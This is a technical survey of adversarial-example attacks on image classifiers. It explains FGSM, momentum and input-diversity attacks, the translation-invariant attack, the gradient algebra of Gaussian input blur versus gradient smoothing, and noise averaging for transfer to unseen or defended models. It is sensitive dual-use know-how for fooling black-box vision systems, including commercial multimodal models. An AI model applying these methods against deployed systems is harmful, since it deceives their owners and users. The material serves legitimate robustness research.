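# Gaussian smoothing of inputs in iterative adversarial attacks and its effect on transfer between models

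## Transfer attacks and Gaussian blur: the background

Gaussian smoothing of inputs is a technique for making adversarial examples that work on models the attacker has never inspected. An adversarial example is an input, most often a photograph, with a small computed change, called a perturbation, that makes a model give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the best-known illustration, in which a network labels a photograph "panda" and the perturbed copy "gibbon", though a person sees no difference between them. An attacker who uses smoothing computes the perturbation on one model and blurs the image slightly at every step of the computation, in the hope that the result will fool another model too.

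Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also found that a perturbation computed for one network could fool another trained on different data.

### Computing the perturbation

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number $J(x,y)$ that measures how badly the network's output for an image $x$ fits the correct label $y$. The attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image so that the loss goes up. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows how: for every pixel value it gives the direction of change that raises the loss, and how fast. To keep the change inconspicuous the attacker also fixes a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the most that any pixel value may move. The problem is then

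$$\max_{x^{adv}} J(x^{adv},y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon ,$$

where the norm on the right is the largest change to any single pixel value. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, many experiments allow 16.

The cheapest attack spends the whole budget at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method:

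$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes suffice. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image 299 pixels on a side has about 268,000 values, so tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the output. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its effects on the output mostly cancel.

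An iterative attack takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a fresh gradient after each:

$$x_0^{adv}=x,\qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x_t^{adv}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv},y)\big)\Big\}.$$

Clipping moves any pixel value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the edge of the budget. The iterative method is much stronger than the one-step method on the model that supplies the gradients. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) used a budget of 16 and fooled the image classifier Inception-v3 on 72.3% of images in one step and on all of them in ten.

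Their own contribution was to let the attack follow a running total of past gradients:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\, g_t+\frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv},y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv},y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}^{adv}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t^{adv}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}.$$

Dividing by the norm puts gradients from different steps on the same scale, and the decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. At $\mu=0$ the formula reduces to the plain iterative attack. At $\mu=1$, roughly the best setting in their tests, $g$ is the sum of all the scaled gradients so far, so directions that recur across steps come to outweigh those that appear only briefly.

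All of these formulas describe untargeted attacks, which aim to cause any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with a chosen wrong label and steps against the gradient to lower the loss for that label.

### Surrogates, targets and transfer

Computing a gradient requires access to the model's weights, which the owner of a private system does not share. The attacker therefore computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose weights are available, and tries it on the target, the private model. If the perturbation also fools the target, it has transferred. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the share that transfers ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data.

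Dong and colleagues suggest that transfer works because different models learn similar boundaries between classes near a given image. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied large classifiers for ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, and found that the boundaries of different models lined up well but their gradients were orthogonal to one another. The surrogate's gradient is therefore a poor guide to the target's, even where the two models classify the image the same way, so an attacker has much to gain from cleaning up the gradient.

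Liu and colleagues also found that untargeted examples transferred easily, whereas targeted examples from a single surrogate almost never made the target model predict the chosen label. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model predicts any wrong class, but a targeted one must produce one particular class, and the direction that leads to that class on the surrogate may lead elsewhere on the target model.

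Researchers measure transfer success in two ways. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a rate over only those examples that already fool the surrogate. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of all adversarial images that the target misclassifies, which is the more common measure in comparisons of attacks. Evidence on iterative attacks shows that the choice of measure can change a conclusion.

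### Clean and defended models

A clean model is one trained on ordinary images with no added defences. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) divides defences into those that change the training and those that change the input.

Adversarial training belongs to the first family. The developer replaces training images with perturbed versions and then trains as usual. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gives a mathematical justification for this procedure. In an early trial on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied the method to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). Against a one-step attack with a budget of 16, their adversarially trained network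 had 73.9% accuracy, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network, but an iterative attack reduced the defended network's accuracy to 1.5%. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) introduced a variant that also trains on images with perturbations from other models, which directly prepares the network for transfer attacks. The resulting networks became the standard hard targets in this literature.

The second family filters the image before the classifier receives it:

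- A denoiser tries to remove the perturbation. An ordinary one leaves a residue, and later layers of the network amplify it. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) therefore trains the denoiser to restore the classifier's internal responses and not merely the pixels.
- Random resizing and padding changes the image's size slightly and surrounds it with a border of random widths. A leading contest entry of this type averaged its predictions over 30 random patterns per image, according to Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*.
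- A median filter replaces each pixel by the median of its neighbours. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) chose it because it removes isolated specks and preserves edges, and lists Gaussian smoothing as an alternative.

So blur was also used as a defence. A fine-grained perturbation may fool an undefended classifier but fail if the input is blurred first.

### Why extra steps can reduce transfer

The iterative attack's strength on the surrogate does not carry over to the target. Kurakin and colleagues measured this in 2016 on four networks of the Inception family. Of the one-step examples that fooled the surrogate, 47 to 59% also fooled another network, compared with 30 to 46% of the iterative examples. An iterative attack aimed at the label the surrogate found least likely transferred worst, at 9 to 15%. They suggested that iterative methods overfit to the parameters of one network. Their raw error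 rates, which include examples that failed on the surrogate, differ much less, at 45 to 55% for the one-step attack and 40 to 51% for the iterative one. The iterative attack's transfer rate is therefore low partly because more of its examples fool the surrogate and so are counted.

In later experiments, Dong and colleagues also found that the plain iterative attack's success on other models fell gradually as they raised the number of steps from one to ten, while the momentum attack's success held steady. They compared crafting an adversarial example to training a model, and Lin and colleagues developed the comparison in detail. The pixels of the adversarial image correspond to the weights, the surrogate to the training data, and the target to the test data. A single step underfits, while many greedy steps fit whatever raises the surrogate's loss, including quirks that no other model shares,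 much as an overtrained model memorises noise in its training set.

Some theory supports the analogy. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) compares one large step with many small ones of the same total length, treating the many-step attack as the limit of infinitely many tiny steps. The many-step perturbation leans more heavily towards the directions in which the surrogate's loss curves most sharply (the top eigenvectors of its Hessian matrix). There is also evidence from a defence. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) padded images from 330 to 331 pixels on a side, which allows only four positions. Iterative examples computed for one position often failed at another, whereas one-step examples mostly survived. The iterative perturbations that failed after a one-pixel shift were fitted to the exact alignment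 of the surrogate's pixel grid.

Momentum is popular, but the reason it helps is not fully settled. Dong and colleagues showed that it makes successive updates point in more similar directions, and argued that this carries the attack past small regions of high loss specific to the surrogate. They also suggested that steadier updates push more pixels to the limit, which makes the overall perturbation larger within the same budget, and that larger perturbations may transfer better.

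### Transforming the input at each step

Model trainers have a standard remedy for overfitting. They augment the data, showing the network cropped, resized or rotated copies of each picture so that it cannot rely on accidental detail. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, applied the remedy to attacks, and took their transformation from the resizing-and-padding defence. Gu and colleagues credit them with the first attack of this kind, which usually goes by the name DIM, for diverse inputs method. At each step, with probability one half, the attacker resizes the 299-pixel image to a random size below 330, pads it with zeros to 330, and computes the gradient through that transformation:

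$$x_{t+1}^{adv}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t^{adv}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(T(x_t^{adv}),y)\big)\big\}.$$

With DIM, the perturbation has to raise the loss at many sizes and positions, so a pattern tied to one pixel alignment helps little. For attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to the related Inception-v4, DIM without momentum raised the success rate from 14.8% to 35.5%, about as much as momentum alone did. Combining DIM with momentum raised it much further.

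| Surrogate and target | One step | Iterative | Momentum | Momentum with DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, budget 16 (Dong and colleagues) | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% | not tested |
| Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, budget 15 (Xie and colleagues) | 23.5% | 14.8% | 36.6% | 63.9% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16, budget 16 (Wang and colleagues) | 54.6% | 36.5% | 57.9% | 71.0% |

The methods rank in the same order in each row, although their success rates differ with the models and images. Defended targets are harder to attack. Xie and colleagues' combined attack from Inception-v3 succeeded 7.0% of the time against the hardest of their adversarially trained networks, up from 4.7% with momentum alone.

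Lin and colleagues explain why transforming the input can improve transfer. Attacking several surrogates at once reliably improves transfer, because a perturbation that fools all of them cannot depend on the quirks of one. But good surrogates take a lot of computation to train and run. If a transformation $T$ leaves the loss roughly unchanged, $J(T(x),y)\approx J(x,y)$, then $f'(x)=f(T(x))$ is in effect a new model that needs no training. Lin and colleagues call this way of deriving models model augmentation. It "bootstraps" transfer by getting from one surrogate the generality that would otherwise take many.

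The derived models share all their weights, so they cannot fully replace separate surrogates. Dong and colleagues reached a success rate of 81.2% on Inception-v4 with momentum and three separate surrogates, while Xie and colleagues reached 63.9% with DIM and one surrogate. The budgets and test images differed slightly, but the comparison suggests that a good transformation provides perhaps half or more of the gain from using three surrogates instead of one.

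### The Gaussian kernel

Blurring is another candidate for $T$. A Gaussian kernel is a small square grid of weights, largest in the middle and falling off with distance according to the bell curve. At $a$ pixels across and $b$ pixels down from the centre the weight is

$$k(a,b)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\left(-\frac{a^2+b^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the weights add up to one. Blurring, or convolving, an image with this kernel replaces each pixel by the weighted average of its neighbourhood. Sigma, the standard deviation, sets how far the averaging spreads, and the size of the kernel sets where it stops. Lin and colleagues used a grid of 7 by 7 pixels and *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) one of 15 by 15, in both cases to smooth the gradient and not the image, which is one of several places where a kernel can enter an attack.

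The amount of blur depends on both the size of the grid and sigma. In a 9-by-9 grid with a sigma of 1, nearly all the weight lies within three pixels of the centre. With a sigma of 10, the corner weights are 85% of the central one, so the blur is close to a plain average over the 81 pixels.

Blurring removes fine detail, where brightness changes quickly from pixel to pixel. For example, a kernel five pixels wide with a sigma of 1 shrinks a perturbation of one-pixel-wide vertical stripes, alternately 16 levels up and 16 down, to about 0.4 of a level. It shrinks a smooth wave of the same height with a 32-pixel cycle by less than 2%. If the surrogate receives only blurred images, the stripes can hardly affect its loss, but the wave still can. The blur has to stay mild, because if the surrogate can no longer classify the blurred image correctly, it fails Lin and colleagues' condition that the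 loss stay about the same.

Some papers use "blur attack" for a different kind of attack, in which the blur itself causes the error and no perturbation is added. In *Blurring Fools the Network*, for instance, Zhao and Li (2020) blurred photographs with a 9-by-9 kernel and a sigma of 10, and ResNet-18 then misclassified 97.1% of them.

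## The mathematics of blurring inside the attack loop

Adding input blur to a momentum attack takes one extra operation per step. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *TESSER*, wrote out the loop for an attack whose surrogates are vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of square patches. Leaving aside the parts specific to transformers, and writing $K$ for the blur, one step goes as follows:

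1. The attacker blurs the current image: $z_t = Kx_t^{adv}$.
2. The surrogate receives $z_t$, which gives the loss $J(z_t,y)$.
3. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a network, carries the gradient back through the surrogate and then through the blur to the pixels of the sharp image: $q_t=\nabla_x J(Kx,y)$ at $x=x_t^{adv}$.
4. The attacker scales this gradient and adds it to the running total: $g_{t+1}=\mu g_t+q_t/\|q_t\|_1$.
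5. The sharp image takes the step: $x_{t+1}^{adv}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t^{adv}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$.

The attacker blurs the image only while computing the perturbation. After the last step, the attacker sends $x_T^{adv}$ unblurred, so the target receives a sharp photograph with the perturbation added. On four surrogates, blurring added only 0.02 to 0.06 seconds to an attack that took 0.35 to 1.24 seconds per image.

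*Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate version. The attack blurs the current image with a 5-by-5 kernel, drops every other row, every other column or both, and repeats this on the smallest result. It then enlarges the six reduced images to the original size and averages the gradients from these and the sharp image. Each step takes seven gradient computations instead of one and, again, changes the sharp image.

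### The gradient through the blur

Write the image as a column of $n$ pixel values. Blurring is linear, so $K$ is an $n\times n$ matrix. Row $i$ holds the weights with which each pixel of the sharp image contributes to pixel $i$ of the blurred one:

$$z_i=\sum_j K_{ij}x_j .$$

A change in the sharp pixel $x_j$ affects the loss through every blurred pixel to which $x_j$ contributes. The chain rule adds up these effects:

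$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_j}=\sum_i \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}=\sum_i K_{ij}\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}.$$

The sum now runs over the first index of $K$, which is multiplication by the transpose:

$$\nabla_x\big[J(Kx,y)\big]=K^{\top}\,\nabla J(Kx,y),$$

where $\nabla J(Kx,y)$ means the surrogate's ordinary gradient, evaluated at the blurred image.

For a convolution, $K_{ij}$ depends only on the offset from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$. A Gaussian kernel gives equal weight to opposite offsets, so $K_{ij}=K_{ji}$ and $K^\top=K$. Multiplying the gradient by $K^\top$ therefore blurs it with the same kernel that blurred the image. Input blur differs from gradient smoothing only in that the surrogate computes the gradient at a blurred image.

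The equality can fail near the borders, depending on how the blur fills in pixels beyond the edge. $K$ stays symmetric if the blur uses zeros, but not if it mirrors the image. With the three-pixel kernel $(1,2,1)/4$, mirroring makes the first blurred pixel half the first sharp pixel and half the second, while the second blurred pixel includes only a quarter of the first sharp pixel. The difference affects only pixels within a kernel's radius of the edge.

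The same algebra works for any linear restriction on the perturbation. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) builds perturbations from low-frequency cosine waves using the inverse discrete cosine transform, which turns a list of wave amplitudes into an image. Its transpose is the discrete cosine transform, so the attacker gets the gradient for the amplitudes by applying that transform to the pixel gradient.

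### Where the kernel can go

An attacker can also blur only the gradient or only the perturbation. The comparison below uses $x$ for the original photograph and $\delta$ for the perturbation that the loop updates. Each direction goes through the momentum and sign steps as before.

| Operation | Surrogate receives | Direction of the step, before the sign | Target receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input blur | $Kx+K\delta$ | $K^\top\nabla J(Kx+K\delta)$ | $x+\delta$ |
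| Gradient smoothing | $x+\delta$ | $K\,\nabla J(x+\delta)$ | $x+\delta$ |
| Perturbation smoothing | $x+K\delta$ | $K^\top\nabla J(x+K\delta)$ | $x+K\delta$ |

With input blur, the surrogate hardly responds to fine detail in $\delta$, so the attack gains little by adding it. However, the loop does not remove fine detail that arises in other ways. Guesmi and Shafique describe the blur as a low-pass filter (one that lets slow variation through) on the evolving perturbation. This is true of $K\delta$, the copy the surrogate receives, but not of the copy that goes to the target.

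Gradient smoothing leaves the surrogate's input sharp. Fine detail in $\delta$ still affects the loss and so can change the next gradient, but the attacker filters that gradient before using it. Sharma and colleagues used a Gaussian filter for this in their 2018 contest entry. They reasoned that smoothing would regularise the gradient, and that the ideal gradient would point in directions that stand out to human perception. Unlike the other two operations, gradient smoothing produces a direction that is not, in general, the gradient of any loss. Input blur follows the gradient of $J(Kx)$ and perturbation smoothing follows that of $J(x+K\delta)$, whereas $K\nabla J(x)$ is an ordinary gradient filtered after it is computed.

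Perturbation smoothing restricts the perturbation that reaches the target model. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) take the gradient of $J(x+F(\delta))$ with respect to $\delta$, where $F$ is a filter, and apply $F$ again to the finished perturbation. Their main filters keep chosen bands of cosine waves, and a variant uses a 7-by-7 Gaussian. The photograph keeps all its fine detail, but the perturbation cannot contain any that $F$ removes. With a Gaussian kernel, the smoothed perturbation stays within the budget because each of its values is a weighted average of values between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. However, this averaging usually makes the perturbation smaller than the budget allows.

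Perturbation smoothing also filters more heavily. If the attacker took plain gradient steps without the sign function, $\delta$ would be a sum of terms $K^\top\nabla J$ and the target would receive $K\delta$, so each gradient would be filtered twice. Two passes of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ equal one pass with $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, so the same $\sigma$ does not give the same amount of smoothing in all three operations.

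*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines noise averaging as the mean of $\nabla J(x+\xi)$ over random Gaussian noise $\xi$. This operation averages the gradients of many noisy images at each pixel without mixing neighbouring pixels.

### Gradient smoothing as an average over shifted images

There is a derivation that obtains gradient smoothing from an explicit goal. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* starts from the observation that clean models tend to rely on similar regions of a picture, while defended models rely on different ones. A perturbation fitted to the surrogate's regions may miss those that matter to a defended target. The proposed remedy is to make the perturbation work on many slightly shifted copies of the image at once:

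$$\max_{x^{adv}}\ \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,J\big(T_{ij}x^{adv},y\big),$$

where $T_{ij}$ shifts the image by $i$ pixels one way and $j$ the other, each between $-k$ and $k$, and the weights $w_{ij}$ are smaller for larger shifts.

A shift is linear, so the chain rule applies as it did to the blur. The transpose of a shift is the opposite shift, which gives

$$\nabla_x\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}J(T_{ij}x,y)=\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,T_{-i,-j}\,\nabla J(T_{ij}x,y).$$

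Computed exactly, this takes $(2k+1)^2$ gradients per step, or 225 for shifts of up to seven pixels. The shortcut is to assume that the surrogate has the same gradient at the shifted image as at the original:

$$\nabla J(T_{ij}x,y)\approx\nabla J(x,y).$$

The attacker then computes only one gradient and adds up weighted, shifted copies of it. This sum is a convolution, $W*\nabla J(x,y)$, where the kernel $W$ is made of the weights. If the weights are Gaussian, the convolution smooths the gradient.

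The paper justifies the assumption by translation invariance, the property that a network recognises an object wherever it stands in the picture. As a check, it reports the average loss of four networks on 1,000 images shifted by up to 10 pixels in each dimension. The loss varied smoothly with the shift. But the derivation needs the gradient to stay the same, and a flat loss does not imply that. Suppose the invariance were perfect, so that $J(T_{ij}x)=J(x)$ for every image. Differentiating both sides gives

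$$T_{-i,-j}\nabla J(T_{ij}x)=\nabla J(x).$$

The gradient would move with the image, so every term of the exact sum would equal $w_{ij}\nabla J(x)$. Since the weights add up to one, the total would be the plain gradient, with no smoothing.

The convolution is correct in a different case, where the gradient stays fixed on the pixel grid while the image moves. The failures after one-pixel shifts in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* suggest that some of a real surrogate's gradient probably behaves this way. An exact average over shifts would cancel patterns tied to the grid and keep fine patterns that follow the object. The kernel removes both, so it is much less selective than the average it is meant to approximate. Its effect on frequencies is a firmer explanation of what it does than this derivation, although Sharma and colleagues, who used the filter before the derivation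 appeared, called its effectiveness "not well-understood".

Later papers have nevertheless kept this interpretation. *Improving the Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator* (2021) extends it to rotation and scaling with a second kernel defined in polar coordinates. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) still describes the convolved gradient as an approximation to using many shifted inputs, but varies the kernel across the image. The kernel approaches a plain average in rough areas, where texture is harder to notice. According to a footnote, the result is technically no longer translation-invariant.

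A blurred image is a weighted average of shifted images, $Kx=\sum w_{ij}T_{ij}x$. Input blur uses the loss on this average image, while the translation-invariant attack is meant to use the average of the losses on the shifted images. For a linear model, the two have the same gradient. For a deep network, they can differ considerably, because each shifted image is a sharp photograph like those the network was trained on, while their average is blurred.

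### Which frequencies a Gaussian keeps

Any pattern of pixel values is a sum of waves, and a symmetric convolution treats each wave separately. It returns the same wave at a different height. If the frequency $f$ counts cycles per pixel, a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the height by

$$H(f)=\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2).$$

The highest frequency that a pixel grid can hold is 0.5, a pattern that alternates from each pixel to the next.

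| Length of cycle | Frequency $f$ | Fraction kept at $\sigma=1$ | Fraction kept at $\sigma=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0.5 | 0.007 | practically 0 |
| 4 pixels | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.00002 |
| 10 pixels | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| 32 pixels | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The Gaussian filter halves the height of a wave with a cycle of about $5.3\sigma$ pixels. At $\sigma=1$ it mainly removes patterns a few pixels across. At $\sigma=3$ it also removes most of a wave with a ten-pixel cycle, which is wide enough to follow stripes or the outline of an eye.

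The formula assumes a continuous Gaussian of infinite extent, and small kernels deviate from it. At a sigma of 0.5, the 3-by-3 kernel of Guesmi and Shafique keeps 57% of one-pixel stripes, while the formula gives 29%. At 0.7, their setting for three of the four surrogates, the kernel keeps 16%. Guo and colleagues' kernel has weights $(1,4,6,4,1)/16$ in each direction and a standard deviation of exactly 1. It removes one-pixel stripes completely and keeps 82% of a wave with a ten-pixel period.

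Reported values of sigma also need care. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* sets $\sigma=k/\sqrt3$ for a kernel of radius $k$, but explains that this makes the radius $3\sigma$, which would require $\sigma=k/3$. For the 15-by-15 kernel, where $k=7$, the formula gives a sigma of 4.0 and the explanation gives 2.3. The kernel keeps less than 1% of the amplitude of a wave with a ten-pixel period at the larger value, and about a third at the smaller. The affine-invariant paper uses the same formula.

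Other filters can replace the Gaussian. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) attack commercial multimodal models, which answer questions about images. They apply the discrete cosine transform to the gradient, multiply each component by $(1-d)^p$, and transform back. Here $d$ runs from 0 for a constant to 1 for the finest diagonal pattern. With $p=1$, the filter keeps about 29% of one-pixel stripes and 86% of a ten-pixel wave, so it falls off more gradually than a Gaussian with a sigma of 1. This is still gradient smoothing, because the surrogates receive the sharp image and the attacker filters the gradient before every sign step.

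### A one-dimensional example

Consider a row of pixels where the surrogate's gradient has a coarse part of 0.3 everywhere and a fine part that alternates between $+1$ and $-1$:

$$1.3,\ -0.7,\ 1.3,\ -0.7,\ \dots$$

The signs alternate, so a plain attack raises one pixel and lowers the next. The coarse part does not affect the step, because the fine part is larger at every pixel.

Smoothing the gradient with the kernel $(1,2,1)/4$ gives $(-0.7+2\cdot1.3-0.7)/4=0.3$ at a pixel with the value 1.3 and $(1.3-2\cdot0.7+1.3)/4=0.3$ at a pixel with the value $-0.7$. This removes the alternating part and leaves the coarse part intact. Every sign is now positive, so every pixel moves up by the full step $\alpha$.

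Whether smoothing helps depends on the target's gradient. Suppose that gradient has the same coarse part, 0.3, and an alternating part of height $c$. To first order, the plain step raises the target's loss by $c\,\alpha$ per pixel, because the coarse part's contributions cancel. The smoothed step raises it by $0.3\,\alpha$ per pixel, because the alternating part's contributions cancel.

| The target's fine part | $c$ | Gain from the plain step | Gain from the smoothed step |
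|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the surrogate's | 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Absent | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Opposite to the surrogate's | −1 | −1.0 | 0.3 |

Smoothing helps if $c$ is below 0.3 and hurts if it is above. In general, an attacker should discard the fine part of the gradient when the two models share less of it than of the coarse part. The first row also applies to the surrogate itself, where smoothing loses 70% of the first-order gain.

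The sign function makes the filter's effect abrupt. The step changes only if the filter makes the fine part smaller than the coarse part. Guesmi and Shafique's kernel with a sigma of 0.5 would leave an alternating part of 0.57 here. That exceeds the coarse part of 0.3, so the signs would still alternate and the step would be the same as with no filter. A sigma of 0.7 would leave 0.16, and all the signs would become positive. A small change in sigma can therefore leave the step unchanged at some pixels and reverse it at others.

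### How the sign step restores fine detail

A smooth gradient does not guarantee a smooth perturbation. Take a smoothed gradient that falls gradually through zero:

$$0.3,\ 0.2,\ 0.1,\ -0.1,\ -0.2,\ -0.3 .$$

Its signs are $+,+,+,-,-,-$. Where the sign changes, two neighbouring pixels whose gradients differ by only 0.2 each move a full step in opposite directions. The sign function has turned a gentle slope into a sharp edge, which contains high frequencies.

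A long wave shows how much. The sign function turns a sine wave into a square wave, which is the sum

$$\frac4\pi\Big(\sin\theta+\tfrac13\sin3\theta+\tfrac15\sin5\theta+\cdots\Big).$$

If the smoothed gradient is a sine wave, taking its sign produces a square wave. About 81% of the square wave's energy (the sum of its squared heights) stays at the original frequency. The other 19% goes to three, five, seven and higher odd multiples of that frequency, none of which were in the smoothed gradient.

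The sign function also turns a small alternating remainder into a full-size alternating step wherever the coarse part of the gradient is close to zero, because the remainder then determines the signs. Filtering each gradient makes such steps rarer but cannot rule them out, because the sign function acts after the filter. A related reason for filtering before every step, given by Yuan and colleagues, is that components specific to the surrogate otherwise accumulate under repeated sign updates.

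Measurements of finished perturbations fit this account. Guesmi and Shafique measured how much of each perturbation's spectrum, on a logarithmic scale, lay outside a central low-frequency band. The share was about 52 to 55% without the blur and 45 to 47% with it. A logarithmic scale makes large differences look small, and the kernel was mild, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the sign. But they show that input blur shifts a perturbation towards low frequencies and still leaves plenty of fine detail in it. Of the three operations, only perturbation smoothing guarantees that the target receives a smooth change, because it alone filters after the last sign step.

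### What the mathematics predicts

Smoothing should make an attack less effective on the surrogate. Among all steps that move no pixel by more than $\alpha$, the plain step $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J)$ raises the loss the most to first order, so a filter that changes any sign at a pixel with a nonzero gradient must lower the first-order gain. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), a defence paper, similarly argues from a linear approximation that the best attack direction always points partly against the direction that would pull the image back towards low frequencies. The effect should be clearest in a one-step attack, because an iterative attack has further steps in which to make up the difference and often fools the surrogate on nearly every image anyway. With gradient smoothing, for instance, the success rate on Inception-v3 fell from 79.6% to 75.4% for a one-step attack but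 stayed at about 98% for a ten-step attack with momentum.

Whether smoothing helps or hurts the attack on the target should depend on which features the source and target models share. It should help most where they share coarse structure but differ in fine detail. It should do little or even hurt where they share fine detail, as two clean models of similar design may. *Season* (2026) describes an attack that separates the high-frequency part of the gradient and directs it at background textures instead of discarding it.

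Blurring inside the attack loop should work well against a target that filters its input. If the target multiplies every image by a filter matrix $F$ before classifying it, its gradient is $F^\top\nabla J'(Fx)$, where $J'$ is the loss of the classifier behind the filter. Fine detail that $F$ removes cannot affect the classification, so any part of the perturbation budget used on it is wasted. Input blur suits such a target particularly well because it computes the exact gradient of a surrogate with a blur in front. If the target were the same surrogate behind the same blur, the attack would not depend on transfer at all. The argument holds only roughly for median filters and trained denoisers, because they are not linear.

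Too large a sigma should reduce transfer in every version, because the filter then removes coarse features that the models share. In the limit, gradient smoothing gives the gradient the same sign at every pixel in a colour channel, so the perturbation becomes a uniform change of brightness or tint, which seldom changes a classifier's prediction. Input blur should fail at a smaller sigma than gradient smoothing, because its surrogate must still be able to classify the blurred photograph, while the surrogate in gradient smoothing always receives the sharp image.

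## Averaging over Gaussian noise and the smoothness of the loss

Noise averaging takes the mean of the surrogate's gradients over many noisy copies of the image. It is also called "Gaussian smoothing", although it smooths the loss rather than the image.

### The smoothed loss

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, the attacker maximises an averaged loss in place of $J$:

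$$J_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[J(x+\xi,y)\big].$$

Here $\xi$ holds one independent Gaussian random number for every pixel value, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible draws. Sigma is now measured in pixel values, so at $\sigma=15$ the noise typically moves each value by about 15 levels out of 255. The exact average is out of reach for a deep network, so the attacker estimates its gradient from $m$ draws at each step:

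$$G_t=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\nabla J(x_t^{adv}+\xi_i,y).$$

The variance-reduced attack takes the usual clipped sign step with $G_t$ in place of the gradient. Each step costs $m$ gradients instead of one.

A model with a single pixel shows what the averaging does. Suppose the loss rises steadily by 0.1 per level, with a ripple on top that repeats every 20 levels:

$$J(x)=0.1x+0.5\sin(2\pi x/20).$$

The slope is $0.1+0.157\cos(2\pi x/20)$, which is negative at about 28% of positions. An attacker who starts there steps the wrong way. Averaging over noise with a sigma of 5 levels shrinks the ripple to 29% of its height. The slope is then positive everywhere, so every step follows the long-run trend.

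The factor of 29% comes from the same formula as for a spatial blur, $\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2)$, but $f$ is now measured in cycles per brightness level instead of cycles per pixel. A spatial blur removes patterns that vary rapidly across the image, whereas noise averaging removes rapid fluctuations in the loss as the pixel values change. If the loss is a linear or quadratic function of the image, noise averaging does not change its gradient, even if that gradient varies sharply from pixel to pixel.

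### Why a jagged loss could harm transfer

The argument for the variance-reduced attack starts from earlier work on "shattered gradients", which found that a deep network's gradient can fluctuate like noise between nearby inputs. Two accurate models approximate the same true division between classes, so their losses should have similar shapes on a large scale. Small ripples in the loss have little effect on accuracy, so they can differ from model to model. Because the gradient at a single point follows the surrogate's own ripples, the attack averages gradients over a neighbourhood to follow the shape that the models share.

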